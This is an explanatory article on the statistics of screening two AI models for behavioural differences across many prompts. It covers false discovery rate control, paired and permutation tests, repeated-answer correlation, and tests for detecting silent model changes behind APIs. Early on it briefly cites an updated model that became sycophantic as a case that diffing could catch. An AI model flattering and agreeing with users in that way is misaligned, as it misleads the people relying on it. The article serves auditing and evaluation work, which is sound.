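# Testing many prompts for behavioural differences between two AI models: false discovery control and held-out confirmation

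## Why do two models that behave alike seem to differ when many prompts are compared?

In a behavioural comparison, researchers give two AI models the same prompts and look for differences in their answers. The models are usually language models, and often one is a retrained version of the other, whose developer wants to know what else the retraining changed. Some comparisons look at a single behaviour, such as how often each model refuses a request. In much wider comparisons, researchers sort a large collection of prompts, called a prompt bank, by hundreds or thousands of properties that might matter, such as whether a prompt mentions a deadline or looks like a test. Each property is called a cue, and the first search for differences across many cues is called a screen.

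Comparing two models on many prompts nearly always turns up some differences, even when the models behave alike, because each extra prompt is another opportunity for a gap to arise by chance. Statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1950s, and researchers in genetics and brain imaging, who also test thousands of hypotheses at once, use the methods they developed.

### Why developers search so widely

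A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes safety testing as limited because benchmarks written by people cover only the risks that people have already thought of. It gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree) after an update in April 2025. Anthropic suggests that comparing the updated model with its predecessor might have exposed the change before release.

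The tool is named after "diff" programs, which show a programmer only the lines of code that changed. It breaks each model's internal activity into units called features and separates out the features that only one model has. When the researchers compared Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed that feature, Qwen discussed the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. They repeated the search five times and found the feature each time.

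A single comparison can produce thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction matter. Anthropic calls the method a "high-recall screening tool", meaning that it finds a large share of the real differences. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, the paper behind the tool, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) tested it on artificial data where they knew the real differences. It found more of them than the older method did, but generally returned more false ones too. They defend this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than flagging too many. That seems right, provided somebody then checks the flagged differences.

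Other searches need only the models' answers. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), language models propose descriptions of how two models differ, and another model checks each description against fresh answers. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes a prompt for an auditing model to turn its observations into a ranked list of behavioural hypotheses. Producing candidates this way takes little effort, so the lists can get long.

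### One model, two runs, two results

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and then draws one, which is called sampling. The same model can therefore refuse a prompt one time and answer it helpfully the next.

A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable token, so its answers should repeat exactly, but they usually don't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a model asked 1,000 times at temperature 0 to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differed because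 the load on the server varied. The number of requests that the hardware processes together changes the order in which it adds up rounded numbers, and the tiny differences that result sometimes change which token is chosen. Software that fixed the order made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly.

Refusals vary in the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts 20 times each on four small models, across four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draws). A language model acting as judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts. When only the seed varied and the temperature stayed at 1.0, it still changed on 13% to 24%.

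Benchmark totals vary far less between runs than results on single prompts. *Jais 3* (2026) reports three runs of each model in an Arabic-language family on every benchmark, with almost 90% of the results staying within one point between runs. The small benchmarks varied most, and on one with 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points. A screen loses this stability because it splits the prompt bank into many small groups and takes a separate result from each.

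Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, shows that outcomes on individual prompts can change often while the overall score barely moves. She kept two models' answers to 500 prompts fixed and reran the judge that picks the better answer, with nothing changed. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome (a win for either model, or a tie) changed on 21.2% of the prompts. Between the first two runs, 105 prompts changed, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled in the total. Comparing those runs prompt by prompt would have turned up about a hundred differences, even though the models' answers had not changed.

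Chance also enters through the choice of prompts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total variance into two parts, one from variation in a model's answers to the same question and one from the choice of questions. Suppose one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, and neither ever varies its answers. A different 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each model's count of right answers has a standard deviation of about 5. Eliminating variation in the answers would therefore not remove the problem, although Wang finds that this variation is usually the larger source of noise when both models are given the same questions.

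*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) urged researchers to treat evaluations as experiments and report standard errors, instead of competing for the highest number. This practice is still far from universal. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for this purpose, notes that two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

### Testing one behaviour

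A researcher compares how often models A and B show one behaviour, refusal, in response to one cue, the mention of a deadline. Given 82 prompts with that cue, A refuses 16 and B refuses 28. The null hypothesis is that the two models refuse such prompts at the same rate. If it is true, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction is about 0.03. This probability is the two-sided p-value.

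By convention, many researchers declare a difference when the p-value falls below 0.05. If the models refuse at the same rate, this cutoff gives a false positive in 5% of cases. Kaplan (2026) found roughly this rate with real models in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, where 2 of 40 model set-ups seemed to differ when compared with themselves on questions about self-interest.

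A p-value of 0.03 means that identical models would produce a gap at least this large 3% of the time, not that there is a 3% chance that the models are the same. How often such a gap comes from identical models depends on how many of the tested cues produce a real difference between the models.

Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size that really exists. Say that A truly refuses 20% of deadline prompts and B 40%. With 82 independent answers from each model, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation) is

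√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 82) ≈ 0.072,

or about 7 percentage points, where 0.3 is the average of the two refusal rates. An observed gap has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to pass the 0.05 cutoff. For 80% of the observed gaps to land beyond that point, the true gap must be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, which makes 2.8 in all, the multiple that Kaplan also uses. Since 2.8 × 7.2 is about 20 points, the test has roughly 80% power. With 20 answers per model it would have about 28%, and the researcher would usually miss a twofold difference in refusals.

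### Testing a thousand cues

Suppose the researcher runs this test on 1,000 cues. The models truly differ on 40 of them, with refusal rates of 20% and 40%, and refuse at the same rate on the other 960. These figures are idealised and rest on a normal approximation, but they show the size of the problem.

| | Flagged at p < 0.05 | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models truly differ | 32 | 8 | 40 |
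| Models do not differ | 48 | 912 | 960 |
| All cues | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Suppose we test 1,000 prompts and the two models really differ on 40 of them. If the test detects 80% of real differences and has a 5% false positive rate, it will flag about 32 of those 40 prompts and about 48 of the other 960. So about 60% of the flagged prompts are false positives, even though each test works as designed. This happens because prompts without a real difference outnumber those with one by 24 to 1.

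The false entries also look substantial. If both models truly refuse 20% of the time on a cue, the test flags it only when their observed refusal rates differ by at least about 12 points. A reader who saw such a gap without knowing how many cues the researcher had tried would probably take it seriously. If no cue made any difference and the tests were independent, the screen would flag about 50 cues, give or take 7. A list of 80 is therefore good evidence that some of the differences are real, but it doesn't show which ones.

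The share of flagged differences that are false depends heavily on quantities a researcher may not know, such as how many cues matter. If only 10 mattered, the same screen would flag about 8 real differences and 50 false ones, so 86% of the list would be false, compared with 20% if 200 mattered. Weaker tests also raise the false share. With 20 answers per model, the screen would find only about 11 of the 40 real differences and still flag the 48 false ones.

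A stricter measure is the probability that the screen produces at least one false positive. If no cue matters and the tests are independent, each test avoids a false positive with probability 0.95, so the probability of at least one among *m* tests is 1 − 0.95^*m*.

| Independent tests | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 100 | 5 | 99.4% |
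| 1,000 | 50 | practically 100% |

Cues in a real prompt bank overlap. For example, a prompt that mentions a deadline may also look like a test. When this overlap makes results tend to rise and fall together, the chance of at least one false positive grows more slowly than in the table. The expected number of false positives stays the same, but they occur in clusters.

The last column shows the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false finding among the set of hypotheses (the "family") over which a researcher wants to control errors. The oldest way to hold it at 5% is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For 1,000 cues, the p-value cutoff would be 0.00005. This would exclude nearly all false differences, but also most of the real ones in the example.

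How strictly to correct for multiple tests depends on how the list of results will be used. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024), a set of notes by a statistician, uses brain scans as its example. A scan divides the brain into small blocks, about 16,000 in one data set, and researchers test each block for a change in activity. At a cutoff of 0.05, they should expect about 800 blocks to appear active even if no activity has changed. A classic 2010 study used a dead salmon to argue for correcting for this problem. But a map of a living brain is still useful with one or two wrong blocks, and insisting on none would hide faint activity that is real.

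A researcher with that attitude can control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all reported findings, counted as zero when none is reported. In the uncorrected screen, this rate is about 60%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the standard rule for choosing a p-value cutoff that keeps it below a set level. When no cue matters, every reported finding is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. When some cues do matter, controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than controlling the family-wise error rate, so the researcher can keep more of the real differences.

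### Why a striking pair of transcripts proves little

A single model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and help on the next. Comparing two models' answers side by side therefore soon turns up a prompt where one helps and the other refuses, even if the models behave alike. Larsen found that one model, given the same request for a copyrighted passage 20 times, refused 10 times, answered partially 7 times and answered fully 3 times. A refusal and a full answer from that set, printed together under different names, would seem to come from two models with different policies.

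Suppose that models A and B both refuse 20% of the time on each deadline prompt. The chance that A complies and B refuses is then 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. If B's true rate is 40%, the chance is 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. Seeing this contrast in one randomly chosen pair of responses therefore doubles the odds that B's rate is 40% rather than 20%, which is weak evidence of a difference. But hardly anyone shows a randomly chosen pair. A researcher who reads 20 pairs and keeps the most vivid will find at least one such contrast 97% of the time when the models are the same and nearly 100% of the time when they differ, so the chosen pair is almost no evidence of a difference. If both models refused 20% of the time, a screen of 1,000 cues with 82 prompts each would produce about 13,000 pairs in which only B refuses and another 13,000 in which only A does.

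Counts over all prompts, including the pairs of answers that point the other way, can separate the two cases. Reading a few transcripts is still a sensible way to come up with ideas. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), a language model typically reads 20 pairs of answers and proposes a difference, which the researchers then test on prompts they set aside.

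## What is compared, and what counts as one observation?

The claim that models A and B differ can mean that their answers differ on at least one prompt. It can also mean that they differ on a particular prompt or cue, such as the mention of a deadline, or that some description of the difference is true, for example that B refuses more often than A when the user is in a hurry. These claims need different tests, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

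### Do the models differ anywhere?

A global test uses all the data at once to test a single null hypothesis, that for every prompt the two models are equally likely to give any particular answer. Such a test is useful to customers who reach a model through a company's service (an endpoint), because they see only its answers. Many companies offer Meta's Llama models this way, for example, and one of them might, without telling anyone, have quantized the model to save money, which means storing its weights (the numbers learned in training) less precisely.

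Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test for this. The customer gives the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, and scores how similar the answers are to one another. The scoring rule, or kernel, counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. If *a* and *a′* are two answers from one model to a prompt, and *b* and *b′* are two answers from the other, the test statistic is

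E[k(*a*, *a′*)] + E[k(*b*, *b′*)] − 2E[k(*a*, *b*)],

where k is the kernel and E is the average over prompts and answers. Statisticians call this quantity the maximum mean discrepancy. When the models are the same, an answer from each is as similar, on average, as two answers from one of them, so the terms cancel except for chance variation. To see how large chance variation can get, the customer can pool all the answers, deal them at random into two groups, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffled values that are at least as large as the real one.

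With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked versions of several models. It flagged 11 of the 31 commercial Llama endpoints tested in summer 2024.

The kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A kernel that counts only identical answers would detect any difference given enough answers, but a small sample may contain no two identical answers. A kernel that counts matching positions works better with few answers, but it can miss some differences, because the statistic can be zero for two models that differ. The test had much less power against a version with 16-bit weights.

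Later methods are cheaper to run or harder to evade. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and many from a local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how highly the local copy ranks its tokens, then finds where the endpoint's score falls among the local scores. If the models are the same, the endpoint's score is equally likely to fall at any position, so its positions over many prompts should be evenly spread. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how far they depart from an even spread. A dishonest provider can't easily recognise the audit, because each prompt looks ordinary and is sent only once.

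Some endpoints also report log probabilities for the first token of an answer. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compare the averages of these after sending only the letter "x". On a set of small, deliberate model changes, their method scored 0.915 and the kernel test 0.670, where the score is the probability of ranking a changed model above an unchanged one. However, only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on one large gateway reported log probabilities.

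Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do without them in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They look for prompts on which two candidates for the first output token are almost tied, so that at temperature 0 even a tiny change in the weights switches which one the model returns. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found 8 lasting changes, one of which matched a provider's public notice that it had replaced the model.

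*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the computation itself. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, over 98% of tokens match exactly, and the auditor only has to measure on trusted hardware how much the rest normally vary.

A global test helps a customer who suspects a silent change, but a developer who has retrained a model already knows that it changed. Gao and colleagues trained a Llama model further on computer code. After a single pass through the training data, their test detected the change on prompts that asked for continuations of Wikipedia passages. A sensitive enough test would probably reject the global null hypothesis after almost any retraining, whether or not users would notice a difference. In a wider comparison, a global test remains useful for checking that an endpoint still serves the same model when the researcher returns to it weeks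 later.

### Which cues, and which descriptions?

To locate a difference, the researcher needs a separate null hypothesis for each prompt or cue. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, test one prompt at a time. They draw several answers from each model, measure how similar the answers are in meaning, and shuffle the answers between the models to get a p-value. When they compared GPT-4 with a range of other models, only two differed significantly from it. The rest were also different models, so the test must have missed their differences because it used too few answers or too coarse a measure of similarity. Rauba and colleagues warn that failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that two models behave identically.

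A researcher can combine many such tests into one global result. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) compare the distributions of text features such as sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They conclude that a model has changed if any feature passes a Bonferroni-corrected cutoff, or they combine the p-values by Fisher's method, which sums their logarithms. Fisher's method assumes independent p-values, which is doubtful for features of the same texts. A global rejection also doesn't identify the cues responsible.

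Someone also has to turn each description into a measurement. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 health questions to the same OpenAI models through the ChatGPT website and through the programming interface that researchers normally use. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words on the website and 268 through the interface, a difference that "longer" describes with little room for error. The team also measured disclaimers, but counted only sentences that contained "I can't" or "I cannot" and limited the model's own role. They chose this narrow rule so that others could reproduce it, but finding fewer disclaimers this way doesn't establish that a model is less open about its limits. When a judge decides whether each answer fits a description, the judge's errors also affect the measurement.

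A description can also get the cause wrong. The prompts in a prompt bank that mention a deadline may come mostly from students who want essays written, and the models may differ on essays. The data would then support the claim that B refuses more of these prompts than A does, but not the claim that mentioning a deadline makes B refuse. To test the causal claim, the researcher would have to compare otherwise identical prompts with and without the deadline.

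### Matching the test to the data

The choice of test depends on whether the answers are yes/no labels or scores, and on whether both models received the same prompts.

| Data | Usual test | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, different prompts for each model | Fisher's exact test | All answers are independent |
| Yes/no, same prompts for both | McNemar's test | Prompts are independent of one another |
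| Scores, different prompts for each model | Mann–Whitney test | All scores are independent |
| Scores, same prompts for both | Wilcoxon signed-rank test | Prompts are independent, and differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis |
| Any measure | Permutation test | Swapping the models' labels would make no difference under the null hypothesis |

In the earlier example, A refused 16 of 82 deadline prompts and B refused 28. Fisher's test holds the total of 44 refusals fixed and computes how often a random division of the 164 answers into two equal groups would split them at least this unevenly. The p-value is 0.052, while the normal approximation gave 0.03. Fisher's test is conservative because counts can only change in whole steps, but a result that falls below 0.05 under one method and above it under another is not strong evidence. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025)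 argues against normal approximations in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points, and a single cue in a screen often has far fewer.

If both models received the same 82 prompts, McNemar's test is the better choice. It ignores the prompts on which they agree and checks whether the disagreements split evenly. Suppose both models refused the same 12 prompts, A alone refused 4, and B alone refused 16. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would have probability 0.012. With the same totals but only 5 shared refusals, the split would be 11 to 23 and the p-value 0.058. Pairing helps most when the models tend to refuse the same prompts, because whatever makes a prompt risky then affects both models and cancels out.

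For scores, such as a judge's ratings of rudeness from 1 to 10, the Mann–Whitney test ranks all the answers together and checks whether one model's ranks tend to be higher. A small p-value doesn't by itself show that the average ratings differ. A permutation test can compare averages or any other measure, but the researcher must shuffle the model labels in a way that matches the study design. With paired data, that means randomly swapping the two models' labels within each prompt.

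### Repeated answers to one prompt

Suppose the researcher has only 20 deadline prompts and collects 10 answers to each prompt from each model. Pairing the answers gives 200 differences, but the ten from any one prompt may share a cause. If a prompt asks about medicine and retraining made B more cautious about medicine, most of that prompt's ten differences will be in the same direction, and an eleventh would add little information.

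*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) gives the standard calculation for repeated runs of a task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in the paired differences that lies between tasks (here, prompts) rather than between repeats of the same one. With *m* repeats, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor called the design effect:

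1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

For ρ = 0.5 and *m* = 10, the design effect is 5.5, so the 200 differences carry about as much information as 200 / 5.5 ≈ 36 independent ones. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the standard error grows by the square root of the design effect, which is about 2.35 here. A researcher who counts 200 independent observations therefore declares a difference whenever the average is more than 1.96 / 2.35 ≈ 0.84 true standard errors from zero, which happens by chance alone about 40% of the time.

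| ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent observations | False positives at a nominal 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 200 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 105 | 16% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 71 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 36 | 40% |

A correlation of 0.5 may be somewhat high. Wang found that when both models get the same questions, variation between answers usually exceeds variation between questions, which implies a correlation below 0.5. But even a correlation of 0.1 triples the rate of false positives.

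These are false positives for the claim that one model refuses more often on average over all deadline prompts. If the models behaved identically on every prompt and each answer were an independent draw, no prompt would favour either model and ρ would be 0. A positive ρ means that B refuses more on some prompts and A refuses more on others. A small sample may happen to contain more of the prompts that favour one model, and the researcher then mistakes this for a general tendency.

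*Who Gets Named* (Żatuchin, 2026) shows how much counting repeated answers as independent can overstate the evidence. Żatuchin asked four models 120 questions, such as who is the best estate agent in a given city, five times each, and recorded whether each answer named a person. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. On nine questions with exact translations, the models named somebody in 36.7% of the answers in English but only 15.6% in the local language. Treating the 180 answers in each language as independent would give a p-value of about 0.000005. Żatuchin reports 0.074 after correcting for the repeats.

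A simple remedy is to average the repeats for each prompt, so that each prompt contributes one difference to the test. Pu and colleagues did this with three runs per question. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, notes that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends the same, and that ecologists have long used the term pseudoreplication for counting repeats as separate observations. It also cites a rule of thumb that the usual clustered standard errors need about 50 clusters, because with fewer they tend to be too small. A researcher with 20 prompts can use the t-distribution instead, which raises the difference detectable with 80% power from 2.8 standard errors to about 2.95.

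### These prompts, or all prompts like them?

A claim about only the 20 prompts tested is easier to support. Only the sampling of answers is then random, so each repeated answer counts as one observation, and the researcher can shuffle individual answers between the models within each prompt. Limiting the claim this way makes sense when the prompts themselves matter, for instance because they are the most common requests a product receives.

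For a claim about deadline prompts in general, the 20 prompts are a sample, and repeats help only up to a point. If ρ is 0.5, 20 prompts can provide no more information than 20 / 0.5 = 40 independent observations, however many answers the researcher collects. Two hundred prompts answered once by each model would provide 200 independent observations, with the same number of answers as 20 prompts answered 10 times each. Similarly, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found that 5 prompts sampled 10 times each worked better for detecting changed models than one prompt sampled 50 times. The new prompts have to differ substantially, though, because 20 variations on one template may provide little more information than the template alone.

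The unit also determines what a reported rate means. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a safety test of Anthropic's Claude 2, in which the model answered 328 harmful prompts five times each. On 4 prompts, it gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal. This puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

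### What a small sample can never show

With few observations, even the most extreme result may not give a small enough p-value. Suppose each model gives 5 independent answers per cue, and B refuses every time while A never does. There are 252 ways to choose which 5 of the 10 answers are refusals, and 2 of them separate the models completely, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value from Fisher's test is 2/252, or about 0.008.

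That would be enough for a single cue, but not for a screen of 1,000. The Bonferroni cutoff at 5% is 0.00005, so no cue could pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% could not report any cues unless at least 80 had this most extreme result. In the running example, only 40 cues make a real difference, and with refusal rates of 20% and 40%, each has about a 0.3% chance of producing a complete separation.

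With 10 answers per model, the smallest possible p-value falls to about 0.00001, which passes the Bonferroni cutoff. A prompt passes only if one model refuses all ten times and the other never refuses, since nine refusals against none gives 0.00012. If the true refusal rates are 20% and 40%, ten refusals against none would happen about once in 90,000 attempts, so a low enough minimum p-value makes a discovery possible but not likely.

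Paired tests have a similar limit, which depends on the number of prompts where the models differ. If all *n* such prompts favour the same model, the smallest two-sided p-value is 2 / 2^*n* for both McNemar's test and the signed-rank test. Pu and colleagues compared disclaimers in two versions of ChatGPT and found a difference on only 3 of 42 questions, so their p-value of 0.250 was the lowest possible. A cue needs at least 16 differing prompts to pass the Bonferroni cutoff for 1,000 cues. Collecting more answers to each prompt does not lower this number if the researcher averages them.

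The number of shuffles also limits a permutation test. Rauba and colleagues add 1 to both the count of extreme shuffles and the total, so 999 shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.001. A screen of 1,000 cues with a Bonferroni cutoff would need at least 19,999 shuffles per cue. The formula in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* omits the added 1 and can return a p-value of exactly zero, which would pass any correction no matter how few shuffles were run.

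## How does false discovery rate control choose which differences to keep?

Once every cue has a valid p-value, the researcher needs a cutoff for how small a p-value must be to keep a difference on the list. The Bonferroni correction sets this cutoff in advance, based only on the number of tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH), which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995, sets it from the p-values themselves. When many p-values are small, the BH cutoff is higher, so differences with weaker evidence can stay, because a long list can contain a few false entries and still be mostly right.

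### The rule, worked on ten p-values

The researcher first chooses q, the highest false discovery rate they will accept, and sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest. If p(k) is the k-th smallest, the rule, as Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, states it, is to find the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ kq/*m*

and reject the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. Rejecting a null hypothesis here means keeping the difference. If no k satisfies the condition, the researcher keeps nothing.

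With ten cues and q = 0.05, the BH threshold rises by 0.005 at each rank. The last column gives the thresholds for Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni.

| Rank k | p-value | BH threshold | At or below it? | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 | No | 0.0063 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes | 0.0071 |
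| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.030 | No | 0.0100 |
| 7 | 0.15 | 0.035 | No | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.040 | No | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.045 | No | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.050 | No | 0.0500 |

The largest rank that passes is 5, so BH keeps the first five cues. These include the cue with a p-value of 0.016, even though it misses its own threshold of 0.015. A stricter procedure that started from the smallest p-value and stopped at the first miss would keep only two cues.

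Suppose the researcher keeps every cue with a p-value of at most *t*. When the models don't differ on a cue, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the researcher should expect at most *mt* false differences. If R cues pass the cutoff, *mt*/R is a cautious estimate of the false share. At *t* = 0.016, three cues pass and the estimate is 0.16/3, or 5.3%. At *t* = 0.024, five cues pass and the estimate is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. The estimated share falls because the two extra cues outweigh the small rise in expected errors. BH uses the largest cutoff at which this estimate is no more than q, and it keeps the third cue because 0.016 is below that cutoff.

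Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005 and keeps two cues. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The divisor can shrink because each rejection leaves one fewer hypothesis that could produce the first false finding. Holm never keeps fewer cues than Bonferroni, but here it also keeps two, because the third p-value, 0.016, is above 0.05/8 = 0.00625. Both methods limit the chance of keeping even one false difference, and that limit does not loosen as more real differences are found.

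Software often reports adjusted p-values, which the researcher can compare directly with q. *Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (2026), which used BH on 252 comparisons between ways of prompting models to write code, defines the adjusted p-value at rank k as the smallest value of *m*p(j)/j over all ranks j from k upwards, capped at 1. For the third cue, *m*p(j)/j is 0.053 at its own rank and 0.0475 at the fourth, so its adjusted p-value is 0.0475.

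BH can reject many more null hypotheses than Holm on real data. Hemerik applied both methods, at a level of 5%, to 279 p-values from a data set on property sales. BH rejected 58 null hypotheses and Holm rejected 36.

### Why the false share averages at most q

The false discovery rate of BH is exactly q times the share of null hypotheses that are true, if the p-values for the true nulls are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of one another and of the other p-values. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Ruodu Wang, 2022) gives a short proof.

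Suppose the models do not differ on one cue, and let *p* be its p-value. Let *r* be the number of cues BH would keep if *p* were replaced with 0. This number depends only on the other cues' p-values. If BH keeps the cue at its actual p-value, it also keeps *r* cues in total, because lowering a p-value that already passes doesn't change which rank is the last to pass. BH therefore keeps the cue exactly when *p* ≤ *r*q/*m*.

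Since *p* is independent of *r* and spreads evenly, this happens with probability *r*q/*m*. When it does, the cue makes up 1/*r* of the list. Its expected contribution to the false share is therefore

(*r*q/*m*) × (1/*r*) = q/*m*.

The length of the list cancels out because a longer list makes it easier for a false difference to get in, but each false difference then makes up a proportionally smaller share of it. If *m*₀ of the *m* null hypotheses are true, their contributions to the false discovery rate add up to q*m*₀/*m*. In the running example, where the models truly differ on 40 of 1,000 cues, BH at 10% has a false discovery rate of 0.1 × 0.96, or 9.6%. Tests such as Fisher's, whose p-values tend to be too large, can only lower this rate.

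### Cues that share prompts and answers

The proof requires each null cue's p-value to be independent of the others, which is rarely true when all the tests compare the same two models. Where cues overlap, one prompt contributes the same pair of answers to several tests, so a chance refusal by B alone widens the gap in each. The same judge also labels all the answers, so one labelling mistake can affect several tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) gave four models the same prompts under five cues in six languages, and fitted a regression that groups the responses to each prompt because they are correlated.

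BH still keeps the false discovery rate at or below q*m*₀/*m* when p-values are dependent, if they satisfy a condition called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS). *False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power* (2024), written for brain imaging, explains that under this condition a small p-value for a true null hypothesis must not make small p-values elsewhere less likely. Overlapping cues often roughly satisfy this, because a chance run of refusals on shared prompts tends to produce several small p-values together. Hemerik adds that BH tends to be conservative when positive dependence is strong.

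However, *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) calls PRDS "quite restrictive", and some designs clearly create negative dependence instead. Suppose the researcher divides the prompt bank into topics and tests whether B's extra refusals on each topic exceed its extra refusals overall. A chance excess on medical prompts raises the overall figure, which makes an excess on every other topic look smaller. Two-sided tests reduce this problem because they consider only the size of a gap, so gaps that move in opposite directions can still produce small p-values together. Hemerik finds that BH often controls the false discovery rate in practice, especially with two-sided p-values. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves a bound for p-values that tend to move in opposite directions, and describes it as the first known bound of this kind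 to avoid the full worst-case penalty.

That penalty comes from a 2001 result by Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli. Whatever the dependence, the false discovery rate of BH is at most

q × (*m*₀/*m*) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*).

For 1,000 tests the sum in brackets is about 7.5, so BH at 10% could in principle have a false discovery rate of 72%. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure divides q by this sum before running BH, which guarantees that the false discovery rate stays at or below q however the tests depend on each other. For the ten p-values above, the sum is 2.93 and the thresholds rise by only 0.0017 per rank, so the procedure keeps two cues.

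Ruodu Wang notes that the bound cannot be improved in general, but reaching it takes extreme dependence, which overlapping prompts are unlikely to produce. Plain BH is usually a reasonable choice for a screen with two-sided tests. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) shows that a version of BH for e-values, which measure evidence on a different scale, needs no such penalty under any dependence.

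### The thousand cues again

The table shows what each rule would keep on average in the running example, with 82 answers per model for each cue. The figures assume independent tests and use the normal approximation.

| Rule | p-value cutoff | Real differences kept | False differences kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 0.05 | 32 | 48 |
| BH, 20% | 0.005 | 20 | 5 |
| BH, 10% | 0.0016 | 14.5 | 1.5 |
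| BH, 5% | 0.0005 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 10% | 0.00006 | 4.6 | 0.06 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.00005 | 4.2 | 0.05 |

BH at 10% therefore keeps about 14 or 15 real differences and 1 or 2 false ones. This list is far better than the uncorrected one, but it omits about 25 of the 40 real differences. Bonferroni at 5% omits about 36. Holm would give nearly the same result as Bonferroni, because dividing 0.05 by 996 instead of 1,000 barely changes the threshold.

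The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure performs surprisingly poorly here. Because it divides by 7.5, its cutoff exceeds the Bonferroni cutoff for the same level only when the list has at least eight entries. Bonferroni at 10% would keep 5 or 6 real differences, slightly more than Benjamini–Yekutieli at 10%, and it holds the false discovery rate below 10% however the tests depend on one another.

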